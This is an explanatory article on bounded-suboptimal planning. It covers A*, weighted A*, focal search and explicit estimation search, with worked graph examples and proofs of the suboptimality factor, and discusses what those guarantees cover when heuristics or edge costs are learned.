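# Bounded-suboptimal planning with learned costs: what the cost guarantees cover

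## Planning as a search for a cheap path, and what a cost bound promises

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Usually many sequences would work, and some cost more than others in fuel, time or money. An optimal planner returns one of the cheapest. A bounded-suboptimal planner returns a plan that costs at most a chosen factor, such as 1.5, times the cheapest, and it often finishes much sooner. The main attraction of the method is that this bound is mathematically proven. But the proof assumes that the action costs are fixed and correct, and sometimes the only costs available are a model's estimates from data. How much of the guarantee still holds in that case is a separate question from how the planner searches, and is harder to answer.

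Planners work on a graph. A state describes one complete situation, such as a robot's position together with everything it carries. An action is an edge from one state to a successor state, and each edge has a cost. A plan is a path from the start state to a state that satisfies the goal, and its path cost is the sum of its edge costs. Below, c is the true cost and C\* is the lowest true cost of any plan.

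Few planners store the whole graph, because it can be too large. The 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four tray, has about ten trillion reachable arrangements. A planner instead starts from one state and generates successors as it needs them. Generating the successors of one state is called an expansion, and researchers usually measure search effort by counting expansions.

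### How A* finds a cheapest plan

The standard algorithm is A\*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) proposed in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. For each state n it has reached, A\* stores g(n), the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far, and h(n), a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the total cost of a plan that passes through n.

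A\* also keeps a list called OPEN, which holds the states that it has generated and not yet expanded. The procedure is short:

1. Put the start state in OPEN.
2. Take out the state with the smallest f.
3. If that state is a goal, stop and return the path to it.
4. Otherwise expand it. Put each new successor in OPEN, and where the new path to an already known state is cheaper than the old one, lower that state's g (and put it back in OPEN if it had left). Go to step 2.

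Suppose there are five towns: a start S, a goal T, and A, B and C in between. The one-way roads cost 3 from S to A, 7 from S to B, 3 from A to B, 2 from A to C, 2 from B to T and 6 from C to T. The first four costs come from a small example in the 1968 paper. The value of h is 7 at S, 4 at A, 2 at B, 2 at C and 0 at T. The search then runs as follows.

| State expanded | OPEN afterwards, with g + h = f |
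|---|---|
| S | A: 3 + 4 = 7; B: 7 + 2 = 9 |
| A | C: 5 + 2 = 7; B: 6 + 2 = 8 |
| C | B: 6 + 2 = 8; T: 11 + 0 = 11 |
| B | T: 8 + 0 = 8 |
| T | stop; the plan S, A, B, T costs 8 |

Expanding A lowers g(B) from 7 to 6, because the detour through A costs less than the direct road. The goal T enters OPEN at a cost of 11, one expansion before A\* finds a lower-cost path to it. A planner that stopped as soon as it generated a goal would have returned the first plan, but A\* continues until the goal has the smallest f in OPEN.

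Waiting to stop until it expands a goal is enough to make A\* optimal if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that h(n) never exceeds h\*(n), the exact cost of the least-cost path from n to the goal. For roads between cities, Hart and colleagues use the airline distance, since no road can be shorter than the straight line. At every moment before A\* stops, some state n′ on a least-cost plan is in OPEN with its g already exact. Its f is g(n′) + h(n′), which is at most g(n′) + h\*(n′), and this equals C\*, the cost of that plan. Suppose that OPEN also holds a goal reached by a path that costs more than C\*. Since h is zero at a goal, the f of that goal is its full path cost, which is larger than f(n′), so A\* expands n′ first. The first goal that A\* expands must therefore have cost C\*.

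One step of this argument is useful well beyond A\*. Since OPEN always contains a state whose f is at most C\*, the smallest f in OPEN, written f_min, is a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest plan. A planner can read off this number in the middle of a search, long before it has found the cheapest plan itself. (The proof that A\* stops at all needs one more assumption, which the 1968 paper states openly: every edge costs at least some fixed positive amount, so that endless chains of nearly free actions cannot occupy the search forever.)

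Many results depend on consistency, a stronger property than admissibility. A heuristic is consistent if it is zero at the goal and never falls by more than the edge cost from a state to its successor, that is, h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′). Airline distance qualifies because driving 6 kilometres cannot bring a car more than 6 kilometres closer to its destination. Every consistent heuristic is admissible, but not every admissible heuristic is consistent. Hart and colleagues give a case in which h is 8 at the start and 1 at a successor 6 units away. Both estimates can be admissible, but 6 + 1 is less than 8, so the second estimate loses information contained in the first, and A\* expands the wrong state. With a consistent heuristic, A\* has always found the lowest-cost path to a state by the time it expands that state, so it never needs to expand a state twice.

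### What optimality costs

A\* must find a cheapest plan and prove that no cheaper one exists. Any state in OPEN with f below C\* might lead to a cheaper plan, so A\* must expand all such states before it can stop. Hart and colleagues proved that, with a consistent heuristic and ignoring ties, every algorithm that guarantees an optimal plan from the same information must expand the states that A\* expands.

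Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, ran A\* on the 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle. Their heuristic was the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. A\* averaged 16 million expansions and about 59 seconds per instance. They also ran weighted A\*, which multiplies the heuristic by a factor and guarantees a plan that costs at most that factor times the minimum. The average fell to 320,000 expansions with a factor of 1.5, and to 41,000 with a factor of 2, which took less than a tenth of a second.

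At a factor of 2, plans cost on average 1.199 times the optimum, so typical plans stayed well below the bound. The reduction in expansions depends heavily on the domain. On maps from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*, where the number of states grows only polynomially with distance, the same factor reduced A\*'s expansions from about 5,000 to about 3,000. A better optimal algorithm also reduces expansions. The strongest optimal method in the comparison, which searches from both ends at once, solved the 15-puzzle with 3 million expansions, still some 70 times what weighted A\* needed at a factor of 2. (The 1968 result does not rule out this improvement, since it concerns searches that work forward from the start.)

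Even a nearly perfect heuristic may not make optimal search tractable. *How Good Is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) considers heuristics that are wrong by no more than a small constant, which makes them far more accurate than most real ones. It shows that A\* must still explore exponentially many states in several common planning benchmarks, even though some of those benchmarks can be solved optimally in polynomial time by other methods. If heuristics this accurate are not enough, the remaining option is to accept a suboptimal plan.

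### Four promises about cost

The planning literature distinguishes several ways to relax the requirement that a plan be optimal. Gilon, Felner and Stern (2016), in *Dynamic Potential Search*, classify algorithms by their guarantee on the returned plan. The table lists these guarantees and the plan costs each would allow if the cheapest plan cost 50.

| Promise | Condition on the plan's cost | Allowed if C\* = 50 |
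|---|---|---|
| Optimal | equal to C\* | 50 |
| Within a factor w | at most w × C\* | up to 60, for w = 1.2 |
| Under a fixed budget | at most the budget | up to 60, for a budget of 60 |
| Any valid plan | none | anything |

The suboptimality factor, w, is at least 1. Some papers write it as 1 + ε, so ε = 0.2 means w = 1.2. When w = 1, the search is optimal.

In the table, the factor and the budget allow the same plans, but they allow different plans when the optimal cost changes. If the optimal cost is 70, no plan fits a budget of 60 and the planner has to report failure, while a factor of 1.2 permits any plan with a cost up to 84. If the optimal cost is 10, the budget permits a plan with six times that cost. A budget suits someone who has a fixed limit on total cost and does not care what the optimum is. A factor limits cost relative to the optimum, but the resulting plan may still exceed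 what the user can accept.

A budget and a factor also differ in what the planner has to work out. A budget is known from the start, so with an admissible heuristic the planner can discard any state whose f exceeds it. With a factor, the limit is w × C\*, but the planner doesn't know C\*, so it uses the lower bound f_min instead. In the five-town example, after the planner expands C, the goal is in OPEN at a cost of 11 and f_min is 8. With w = 1.5, the planner can return that plan, because no plan costs less than 8 and 11 is less than 1.5 × 8 = 12. With w = 1.2, the limit is 9.6, so the search has to continue.

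The weakest guarantee, that the plan is valid, comes from methods such as greedy best-first search, which ignores g and always expands the state with the smallest h. Thayer and Ruml's slides *A Survey of Suboptimal Search Algorithms* compare it with A\* on grids where obstacles fill 35% of the cells. Greedy search generated far fewer states than A\* but returned higher-cost paths. Weighted A\* with w = 1.5 fell between the two.

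Planning competitions use similar divisions. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) lists an optimal track, a cost-bounded track with a budget, an agile track that rewards speed, and a satisficing track in which plans should be as good as possible but need not be optimal. None of the four sets a factor w. The numeric tracks of the 2026 International Planning Competition keep the optimal, satisficing and agile divisions. Outside planning, "satisficing" means accepting the first option that meets a set standard, but a planner with no cost bound has no such standard beyond reaching the goal.

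### Where learning can enter

So far, people who understood the problem have supplied the heuristic and the edge costs. A learned model can be used instead at three points in the search, and its effect on the suboptimality factor differs greatly between them.

The mildest use of a learned model is to let it choose the order in which the planner expands states. Explicit Estimation Search, which Gilon and colleagues test in their experiments, does this. As it searches, it measures the errors of its admissible heuristic and uses them to learn corrected estimates of the remaining cost and the number of remaining steps. These estimates may well be too high, but they only influence which state is expanded next, and the algorithm restricts that choice to states whose f is at most w × f_min, computed with the original admissible heuristic. The returned plan's cost therefore stays within a factor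 of w of the optimum, even if a badly trained model makes the search much slower.

A model can also replace the heuristic h. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the learned estimate from exceeding h\* at some states, and f_min may then no longer be a lower bound on the optimal cost. Suppose that a model puts h(B) at 10 in the five-town example, where the correct value is 2. After the planner expands A and C, B has f = 16 and the goal has f = 11. A\* follows its rules correctly by selecting the goal, but the plan it returns has cost 11, while the optimal plan has cost 8.

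The last possibility is that a model supplies the edge costs, giving a learned cost ĉ in place of the true cost c. Suppose the heuristic has its original values again, but the model estimates the cost of the road from B to T as 6 when it is really 2. The plan through B now appears to cost 12 and the one through C still costs 11, so A\* returns the plan through C. That plan is optimal under the learned costs, and the heuristic is admissible for them too, so every step of the proof still holds. Under the true costs, however, the returned plan costs 11 and the optimal plan costs 8, a ratio of 1.375, even though the nominal factor is 1.

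The search could not have revealed this, because a suboptimality factor applies only to the costs the planner received. It guarantees that the returned plan costs at most w times as much as the lowest-cost plan, when both are measured using those costs. Hart and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 1968. They wrote that how to assign costs so that the graph reflects a real problem was beyond the scope of their discussion, and they left it to the investigator to make sure that the model was adequate.

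## Weighted A*: inflating the heuristic for speed

Weighted A\* was the first algorithm to guarantee a suboptimality factor, and it remains the most popular one that does. Ira Pohl introduced it in 1970. It needs an admissible heuristic, and it changes only the order in which A\* expands states. A\* takes the state with the smallest g(n) + h(n) out of OPEN, while weighted A\* takes the state with the smallest

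f′(n) = g(n) + w · h(n).

Multiplying h by w > 1 gives the estimated remaining cost more weight than the cost of the path so far. A state that seems close to the goal moves up the queue even if the path to it has a high cost, so the planner returns to earlier alternatives less often. With w = 1 the algorithm is A\*. As w grows, g matters less, and the order of expansion approaches that of greedy best-first search.

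A graph with four states shows the effect. The edge from S to A costs 2, and the edges from A to the goal G, from S to B and from B to G cost 4 each. The heuristic is 5 at S, 4 at A and 1 at B. It is exact at A but much too low at B, where the true remaining cost is 4.

| Entry in OPEN | g | h | A\* priority, g + h | Priority with w = 2, g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
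| G, reached through B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Both algorithms expand S and then B, which puts G in OPEN at a cost of 8. A\* next expands A, because A's priority of 6 is lower than G's 8, and finds the plan through A that costs 6. Weighted A\* gives A a priority of 10, so it selects G and returns the plan that costs 8. It expands two nodes instead of three, and its plan costs 1.33 times the cheapest, within the permitted factor of 2.

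### Why the factor holds

The proof starts from the same fact as the proof for A\*: until the search stops, OPEN contains some state n on a cheapest plan, with g(n) already exact. Suppose weighted A\* now selects a goal that it reached at cost C. Since h is zero at the goal, the priority of that goal is C, and no other priority in OPEN is smaller. Therefore

C ≤ g(n) + w · h(n) ≤ g(n) + w · h\*(n) ≤ w · (g(n) + h\*(n)) = w · C\*.

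The first inequality comes from the selection rule and the second from admissibility. The third holds because w is at least 1, so multiplying g(n) by w cannot make it smaller. In the small graph, n is A and the chain is 8 ≤ 10 ≤ 10 ≤ 12.

All three inequalities can be loose, so plans usually cost much less than the factor allows. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) examine each step of the proof for overestimation. They mainly object to the third step, which multiplies g(n) by w only to simplify the formula. Without that step, the limit is w · C\* − (w − 1) · g(n). If w is 2 and n lies halfway along the optimal plan, the returned plan can cost at most 1.5 times the optimum.

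### Promised and actual cost

To measure the gap, Holte and colleagues ran weighted A\* on 568 problems from the International Planning Competition, with six admissible heuristics and factors from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics the median ratio of plan cost to optimal cost was 1.0 at every w, so at least half of the plans were optimal even when the factor allowed them to cost 16 times the minimum. Three quarters of the plans stayed below a ratio of 1.15. The sixth heuristic did slightly worse, with a median that rose to 1.1 at w = 16. Ratios above the square root of w were rare:

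| Promised factor w | Square root of w | Plans above the square root, out of 568 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 73 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 47 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 8 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0 |

These problems are probably easier than average. They include only problems that an optimal planner had already solved, because the comparison required the optimal cost, and they exclude any that at least one combination of heuristic and factor failed to solve within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. On the 15-puzzle, a pancake-sorting puzzle and a vehicle-routing problem, the median ratio was above 1.0 from w = 2 upwards, though the worst ratios were smaller than in the competition problems. Similarly, in the 15-puzzle runs described earlier, plans averaged about 20% above the optimum at a factor of 2.

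A user can bound the suboptimality of a particular plan without relying on such averages. When the search ends, f_min is still a lower bound on C\*, so the plan costs at most C / f_min times the optimum. In the small graph, weighted A\* stops with A in OPEN at an unweighted f of 6. The bound is therefore 8 / 6 = 1.33, which in this case equals the true ratio.

Holte and colleagues derive a second certificate from the weighted priorities. At each point in the search, some node in OPEN has the smallest priority. Let F be the largest of these smallest priorities, and let g_min be the smallest g in OPEN at the point where F occurs. Then the ratio of the plan's cost C to the optimal cost is at most C · w / (F + (w − 1) · g_min). In one of their examples, w is 10, the plan costs 22, the optimum is 20, F is 182 and g_min is 0, so the certified ratio is 220 / 182, or about 1.2. They prove that C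 / f_min is at least as tight when the heuristic is consistent.

Weighted A\* usually stops when a goal has the smallest weighted priority in OPEN. Shperberg and colleagues point out that it can sometimes stop sooner, as in the five-town example, by comparing the cost of its best plan so far with w · f_min. This test never succeeds later than the usual one, because w · (g + h) is at least g + w · h. However, the planner must also track the smallest unweighted f, which may mean keeping OPEN in two orders, so fewer expansions don't always mean less time.

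### Expanding a state twice

The proof above assumes that the planner acts on every cheaper path it finds, including paths to states it has already expanded. A\* with a consistent heuristic never finds a cheaper path to an expanded state, but weighted A\* can, because w · h can fall by up to w times the edge cost from one state to the next and is then no longer consistent.

If we remove C from the five-town map in the previous section and raise the cost of the road from B to T from 2 to 10, the lowest-cost plan is S, A, B, T, at a cost of 16. With w = 3, B has priority 7 + 6 = 13 and A has priority 3 + 12 = 15, so the planner expands B first and puts T in OPEN with priority 17. It then expands A and finds a path to B that costs 6 instead of 7. It can either expand B again and return the plan that costs 16, or leave B closed and return the one that costs 17.

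If h itself is consistent, the planner can ignore the discovery and still guarantee the factor w, because it never expands a state whose g is more than w times the exact cost of reaching it. To see why, suppose this bound has held so far and the planner is about to expand n.

1. On the cheapest path to n, let m be the first state that the planner has not yet expanded. If m is the start state, its g is 0 and exact. Otherwise the planner has expanded the state just before m, whose g was within the factor, so g(m) is within the factor as well.
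2. The planner selected n, and m was also in OPEN, so g(n) + w · h(n) ≤ g(m) + w · h(m).
3. Let k be the cost of the path from m to n. By consistency, h(m) ≤ k + h(n), which gives g(n) ≤ g(m) + w · k.
4. Since g(m) is at most w times the exact cost of reaching m, g(n) is at most w times the exact cost of reaching n.

When n is the goal, this means the plan costs at most w · C\*. If h is admissible but inconsistent, step 3 fails, and a planner that skips re-expansions may return a plan that costs more than w · C\*.

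Chen and Sturtevant (2019) report in *Conditions for Avoiding Node Re-Expansions in Bounded Suboptimal Search* that weighted A\* was for a long time the only established bounded-suboptimal algorithm that could skip re-expansions. Skipping them can still cause problems in combination with other techniques. In *Avoiding Node Re-Expansions Can Break Symmetry Breaking*, Carlson, Harabor and Stuckey combined it with methods based on Jump Point Search, which speeds up pathfinding on grids by not exploring equivalent paths more than once. The combined search sometimes reported no path to a target when one existed.

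### When a larger w makes the search slower

A larger w reduces the number of expansions on many standard problems, as people usually assume, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, tested weights from 1.1 to 20, with A\* and greedy search as the two extremes. In several domains, the number of expansions fell at first as w increased and then rose. In two of them, greedy search expanded more states than A\*.

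They then looked for a property of the heuristic that would predict the slowdown. The table gives some of their measurements. The first column of figures is the average error of h as a percentage of h\*, and the other two are Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Domain | Error of h | Correlation of h with remaining cost | Correlation of h with remaining steps | Effect of a very large w |
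|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 29% | 0.97 | 0.97 | faster |
| 11-puzzle, every move costs 1 | 33% | 0.71 | 0.71 | faster |
| TopSpin, turning 3 disks | 21% | 0.59 | 0.59 | faster |
| TopSpin, turning 4 disks | 20% | 0.28 | 0.28 | slower |
| 11-puzzle, moving tile n costs 1/n | 29% | 0.67 | 0.37 | slower |
| City Navigation, 4 links | 37% | 0.71 | 0.09 | slower |
| City Navigation, 5 links | 31% | 0.95 | 0.09 | about as fast as the best w |

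The heuristic's average error is a poor predictor of whether a large w speeds up the search. In the ordinary 11-puzzle (a three-by-four version of the 15-puzzle), the heuristic is off by a third, yet a large w works well. In TopSpin with four disks, the error is smaller, but a large w slows the search. The correlation between h and the number of remaining steps is a much better predictor, because greedy search reaches a goal quickly if the states with the lowest h are also few steps away from one.

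In City Navigation, which Wilt and Ruml designed for the study, h can track the remaining cost closely but the remaining steps poorly. The domain has 150 small cities on a large map, each with 150 places, and all roads in and out of a city meet at one place. Two places in the same city have almost the same straight-line distance to a goal elsewhere on the map, even if one is next to the exit and the other is many steps from it. With five links instead of four, routes are more direct, and h correlates so closely with the remaining cost (0.95) that its poor correlation with steps does little harm.

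The study covers only eleven variants of seven domains, and its dividing line, somewhere between 0.37 and 0.59, comes from the same data it explains. Later work supports the idea better. Wilt and Ruml constructed heuristics automatically using a related measure, the rank correlation between h and the distance to the goal (*Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, 2016). For greedy search, these heuristics were more effective than those built by methods intended for optimal search.

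Many people use w only to control speed and don't care about the guarantee. In *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Wissow, Yu and Ruml (2024) asked how much speed these users lose by keeping a bound they don't need. Their alternative, Speed\*, orders states by g + h + s′ · d, where d estimates the number of remaining steps and s′ sets the weight on that estimate. It returns the first plan it generates, with no bound on the plan's suboptimality. It often outperformed both weighted A\* and a more elaborate bounded-suboptimal method that maintains three queues. Users who do need the bound have to accept some of this overhead, and because the largest w may not be the fastest, it can help to try several values.

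### Choosing where the slack goes

The factor limits the total cost of a plan, but the excess cost can occur in any part of it. Weighted A\* applies the same weight from start to goal. Chen and Sturtevant looked for other priority functions that maintain the factor without re-expansions, and found two that could outperform Weighted A\*.

It helps to divide the priority of weighted A\* by w, which leaves the order of states unchanged and gives g/w + h. This equals h at the start, where g is 0, and g/w at the goal, where h is 0. Any priority function with these two end values yields the factor so long as the search never selects a goal with a priority above C\*, since g/w ≤ C\* means g ≤ w · C\*. Further conditions on how fast the priority may change between the two ends make sure of this. The two functions that Chen and Sturtevant derived are

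XDP = [g + (2w − 1)h + √((g − h)² + 4wgh)] / 2w

XUP = [g + h + √((g + h)² + 4w(w − 1)h²)] / 2w.

The names stand for convex downward and convex upward parabola, after the curves that connect states of equal priority when g is plotted against h. Under XDP, the weight on h is 1 near the start and rises to 2w − 1 near the goal. With w = 2, the search behaves like A\* at first and like weighted A\* with a weight of 3 at the end. XUP does the reverse, allowing more suboptimality early in the path and little near the goal. Both require a consistent heuristic. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Avoiding Reopenings in Best First Suboptimal Search* (Chen and Sturtevant) later gave a simpler proof that covers a wider class of functions.

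Neither distribution is best on every problem. Hami and Sturtevant (2025), in *Suboptimal Search with Dynamic Distribution of Suboptimality*, report that XUP performs poorly on the 15-puzzle but very well on Race Track, a driving problem where the car keeps its speed between moves. A two-piece variant of XDP, which runs A\* while g is below h and then switches to the weight 2w − 1, does well on the 15-puzzle and badly on Race Track.

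The paper also constructs a graph in which the optimal plan has four edges and costs 160, while another plan has two edges and costs 320. The second plan costs exactly twice the optimum, so it is allowed when w = 2, and a search could find it in two expansions. None of Weighted A\*, XDP, XUP and the two-piece functions finds it. A priority function tailored to the graph does, but it would do badly on most other graphs.

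Dynamic Suboptimality Weighted A\* sets the weights during the search. It divides states into regions according to the ratio of g to h, which is 0 at the start and grows as the search approaches the goal. When the search first generates a state in a new region, a policy assigns that region a weight between 1 and 2w − 1. The algorithm narrows this range whenever a weight in it could violate the overall suboptimality factor w, and it rescales the priorities so that they match at the border between regions. Since it never changes the weight of an existing region, it doesn't have to reorder OPEN.

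One policy compares the cost of each new edge with the heuristic's estimate of the distance between its ends. If the cost is higher, the search has probably entered a high-cost area that the heuristic doesn't account for, and the policy assigns the highest weight allowed to get the search through quickly. Another policy raises the weight when most of the recent expansions fall in older regions, a sign that the search has stalled.

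The gains were largest on problems where Hami and Sturtevant had multiplied the edge costs in one area by 2w − 1 without adjusting the heuristic. On two such sets, random grids and the 15-puzzle, the dynamic method needed almost ten times fewer expansions than the best fixed method. This test favours the dynamic method, because they designed its first policy for this kind of change. The advantage disappeared on mazes with a weak heuristic but returned with a better one. Looking up each state's region also slowed the method, which performed 20% to 50% fewer expansions per second than its competitors on grid maps, depending on the implementation.

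### Lowering w while time remains

Choosing w in advance is awkward without knowing how long the search will take. An anytime planner avoids the choice by returning a plan quickly and then improving it until time runs out. The best-known anytime planner based on weighted A\* is Anytime Repairing A\* (ARA\*), which Maxim Likhachev, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun published in 2003.

ARA\* starts with a large w, reports the plan it finds, then lowers w and continues the search with the states it already has. It expands each state at most once per round. If it finds a cheaper path to a state it has already expanded in that round, it puts the state on a separate list. The next round starts by moving these states back into OPEN and recomputing every priority with the new w. After each round, ARA\* can report a proven factor, the smaller of w and C / f_min, where f_min is now taken over both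 OPEN and the separate list.

On the small graph at the beginning of this section, the first round with w = 2 expands S and B and returns the plan that costs 8, with a proven factor of 1.33. If the user allows another round with w = 1, OPEN contains A at 6 and G at 8. ARA\* expands only A and returns the plan that costs 6. Over both rounds, it expands the same three states as A\*, and the user has a usable plan after the first two.

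However, reusing earlier work does not always help. Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2009), in *The Joy of Forgetting*, ran greedy search and then weighted A\* with decreasing weights for the 2008 planning competition, which gave planners 30 minutes to find the best plan they could. Independent runs, each starting from an empty OPEN list, seemed to perform better than one continued search. A plausible explanation is that a continued search inherits many states that a large w favoured, and spends its time improving the end of a plan whose first steps were poor. Anytime planners also rely on a large w finding a first plan quickly, so in a domain such as City Navigation with four links even the first plan may arrive late.

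### Searching from both ends

All the algorithms so far search only forward from the start. Shperberg and colleagues apply weighting to bidirectional search, which also searches backward from the goal and finds a plan when the two searches meet. They build on BAE\*, the strongest optimal method in their 15-puzzle comparison.

BAE\* uses the fact that each search can check the other's heuristic. When the forward search reaches a state n at cost g(n), the backward search has its own estimate of the cost between the start and n. The difference d(n) between g(n) and this estimate measures how far the backward heuristic falls short on that path. BAE\* adds d(n) to g(n) + h(n), and the weighted version, WBAE\*, uses the priority

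g(n) + w · h(n) + λ · d(n),

where λ can be any number up to w. It stops when its best plan costs no more than the average of the two smallest priorities, one from each OPEN list. For BAE\* with a consistent heuristic, this average never exceeds C\*. Each priority in WBAE\* is at most w times the corresponding priority in BAE\*, so here the average never exceeds w · C\*, and neither does the cost of the returned plan.

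Any bounded-suboptimal search has to find a plan and prove that it is good enough, and the choice of λ affects both. A large λ raises the lower bound faster, but it delays the states with high g that the search must expand to complete a plan. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a five-state graph whose cheapest plan costs 5. With w = 1.1 and λ = w, the search finds this plan and can stop at once, because the average is 5.14. With λ = 1/w², the average is about 4.80, and the search has to expand another state. With w = 5, the proof is easy, and the larger λ causes the extra expansion. Shperberg and colleagues therefore suggest a large λ when the heuristic is weak and w is small, and a small λ otherwise.

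The extra bookkeeping also takes time. On the 15-puzzle, averaged over the weights tested, WBAE\* with λ = w performed 336,000 expansions per second, against 524,000 for weighted A\*, so it finishes sooner only if it needs over a third fewer expansions. On the pancake puzzle, where each expansion takes far longer, WBAE\* had the higher rate, at 61,000 per second against 56,000. No algorithm in the comparison was best under all conditions.

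## Focal search: choosing freely among states that keep the bound

Weighted A\* uses the priority g + w · h to pick the next state to expand, and the proof of the factor depends on that priority, so a planner with better information about where the goal lies can't simply use it. Focal search uses separate criteria for choosing the next state and for guaranteeing the factor. Judea Pearl and Jin Kim introduced it in 1982 under the name A\*ε. Later authors mostly keep that name for the version that expands whichever permitted state seems nearest to the goal, and call the general method focal search.

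The planner keeps OPEN sorted by f = g + h, as in A\*, so it always knows f_min. It also keeps a second list, FOCAL, which holds the states in OPEN that satisfy

f(n) ≤ w · f_min.

At each step, the planner picks a state from FOCAL by any rule. If the state is a goal, the search ends. Otherwise, the planner expands it and puts each successor in OPEN, and also in FOCAL if the successor's f is within the limit. When f_min rises, the limit also rises and more states qualify for FOCAL.

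Take the five-town map from the first section, with w = 1.5. After the planner expands S, town A has f = 7 and town B has f = 9. The limit is 1.5 × 7 = 10.5, so both are in FOCAL. Suppose the rule is to pick the town with the fewest roads left to the goal. B is one road away, so the planner expands it and finds T at a cost of 9, which is within the limit but above the optimal cost of 8. It returns this plan after two expansions, while A\* needed four.

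### Why any order will do

The proof takes one line. Suppose the planner picks a goal from FOCAL, and the path to it costs C. Since h is zero at a goal, C is also its f, and therefore

C ≤ w · f_min ≤ w · C\*.

The first inequality is the condition for being in FOCAL. The second holds because h is admissible, which makes f_min a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest plan.

The proof holds for any rule for picking from FOCAL, including one that follows a neural network, picks at random or is deliberately bad. On the same map with w = 1.2, a bad rule might lead the planner to the plan that costs 11 first, but that plan stays out of FOCAL, so the planner has to go on to the one that costs 8. The search also ends under any rule if every edge costs at least some fixed positive amount and every state has finitely many successors, because then only finitely many paths cost w · C\* or less.

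The proof requires the planner to act on every cheaper path it finds, including paths to states it has already expanded. Otherwise OPEN may no longer contain a state that lies on a cheapest plan and has its exact g, and f_min could rise above C\*. Weighted A\* with a consistent heuristic can skip re-expansions, but the argument for that relies on expanding states in order of weighted priority, which focal search need not do. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020), which applies focal search to routes among moving obstacles, warns that re-expansions can make the running time exponential in the number of states.

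Weighted A\* is itself a focal search, although it keeps no separate list. Let n be the state with the smallest weighted priority, and m the state with the smallest f. Gilon and colleagues give the chain

f(n) ≤ g(n) + w · h(n) ≤ g(m) + w · h(m) ≤ w · f(m) = w · f_min,

so every state that weighted A\* expands would have been in FOCAL anyway. They note that nearly all bounded-suboptimal algorithms fit this framework, and differ only in which state they pick.

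Because the suboptimality factor is the same whichever state the planner picks from FOCAL, designers can order FOCAL to suit the application. *Multi Graph Search for High-Dimensional Robot Motion Planning* (2026) describes a planner that orders it by an inadmissible heuristic, which gives stronger guidance than the admissible one in cluttered spaces. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) explains that when planning collision-free routes for many agents, focal search can also return f_min alongside the plan, as a certificate of the bound.

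### Why heading for the nearest goal can stall

One rule is to expand the state in FOCAL with the smallest d(n), an estimate of the number of steps left from n to the goal. This rule worked on the five-town map but often performs badly on larger problems.

Suppose h is 80 at the start, and each action along the best route costs 10 but lowers h by only 8. The plan has ten actions and costs 100, and f rises by 2 with every step. Suppose also that OPEN holds many other states with f = 80. With w = 1.2, the limit is 1.2 × 80 = 96, so the planner can follow the route for eight steps. The ninth state has f = 98 and doesn't qualify. The planner turns to other states that are nearly as close to the goal, and their successors soon exceed the same limit.

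The planner cannot admit the goal until f_min reaches 100 / 1.2, or about 83.3, so it must first expand every state in OPEN with a smaller f. Those states tend to lie near the start, where d is large, so an order based on d expands them last. Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) state in *Probabilistic Focal Search* that no focal search can return a plan while f_min is below C\* / w, because every goal costs at least C\*. A planner therefore has to expand some states to raise f_min, however good its guidance.

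Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information*, trace the problem with focal search to a conflict between ordering states by f and ordering them by d. An admissible h usually underestimates, so f tends to rise along a path while d falls. The state with the smallest d is then often the one with the highest f in FOCAL. Its successors have f values too high to enter FOCAL, so FOCAL keeps emptying and refilling.

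### Explicit estimation search

Their remedy is explicit estimation search (EES), the algorithm from the first section that learns from the errors of its heuristic. It ranks states by what a plan through them will probably cost. Besides h, it uses best guesses of the remaining cost (ĥ) and the number of remaining steps (d̂).

A user can supply these two guesses, or EES can work them out itself. If h were perfect, the f of a state would equal the smallest f among its successors, so any rise is h's error over a single step. The planner averages these errors into e and sets ĥ(n) = h(n) + e · d̂(n), with d̂ corrected in a similar way. On the route above, e is 2 and ten steps remain at the start, so ĥ is 80 + 2 × 10 = 100, the true cost. The sum f̂ = g + ĥ then stays at 100 all the way to the goal, while f climbs from 80 to 100. Thayer, Dionne and Ruml point out in *Learning Inadmissible Heuristics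 During Search* (2011) that this kind of learning needs no training examples and fits the estimates to the problem at hand.

EES forms a pool of promising states, those with f̂ at most w times the smallest f̂ in OPEN. It then chooses as follows:

1. Take the state in the pool with the smallest d̂. If its f̂ is at most w · f_min, expand it.
2. Otherwise take the state in OPEN with the smallest f̂. If its f̂ is at most w · f_min, expand it.
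3. Otherwise expand the state with the smallest f, which helps to raise f_min.

Suppose OPEN holds three states.

| State | f | f̂ | d̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 130 | 20 |
| Y | 108 | 120 | 15 |
| Z | 125 | 145 | 4 |

With w = 1.5, the limit is 150 and EES expands Z, the state closest to a goal. With w = 1.25, the limit is 125. Z still satisfies the condition for FOCAL, so A\*ε would expand it, but EES estimates that a plan through Z would cost 145 and expands Y instead. With w = 1.1, the limit is 110. The estimated costs of plans through Y and Z are both above the limit, so EES expands X to raise f_min.

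The factor w still holds because ĥ is never below h. A state with f̂ ≤ w · f_min therefore also has f ≤ w · f_min, so it belongs to FOCAL. If a learned ĥ can fall below h at some states, the planner can use the larger of the two at those states.

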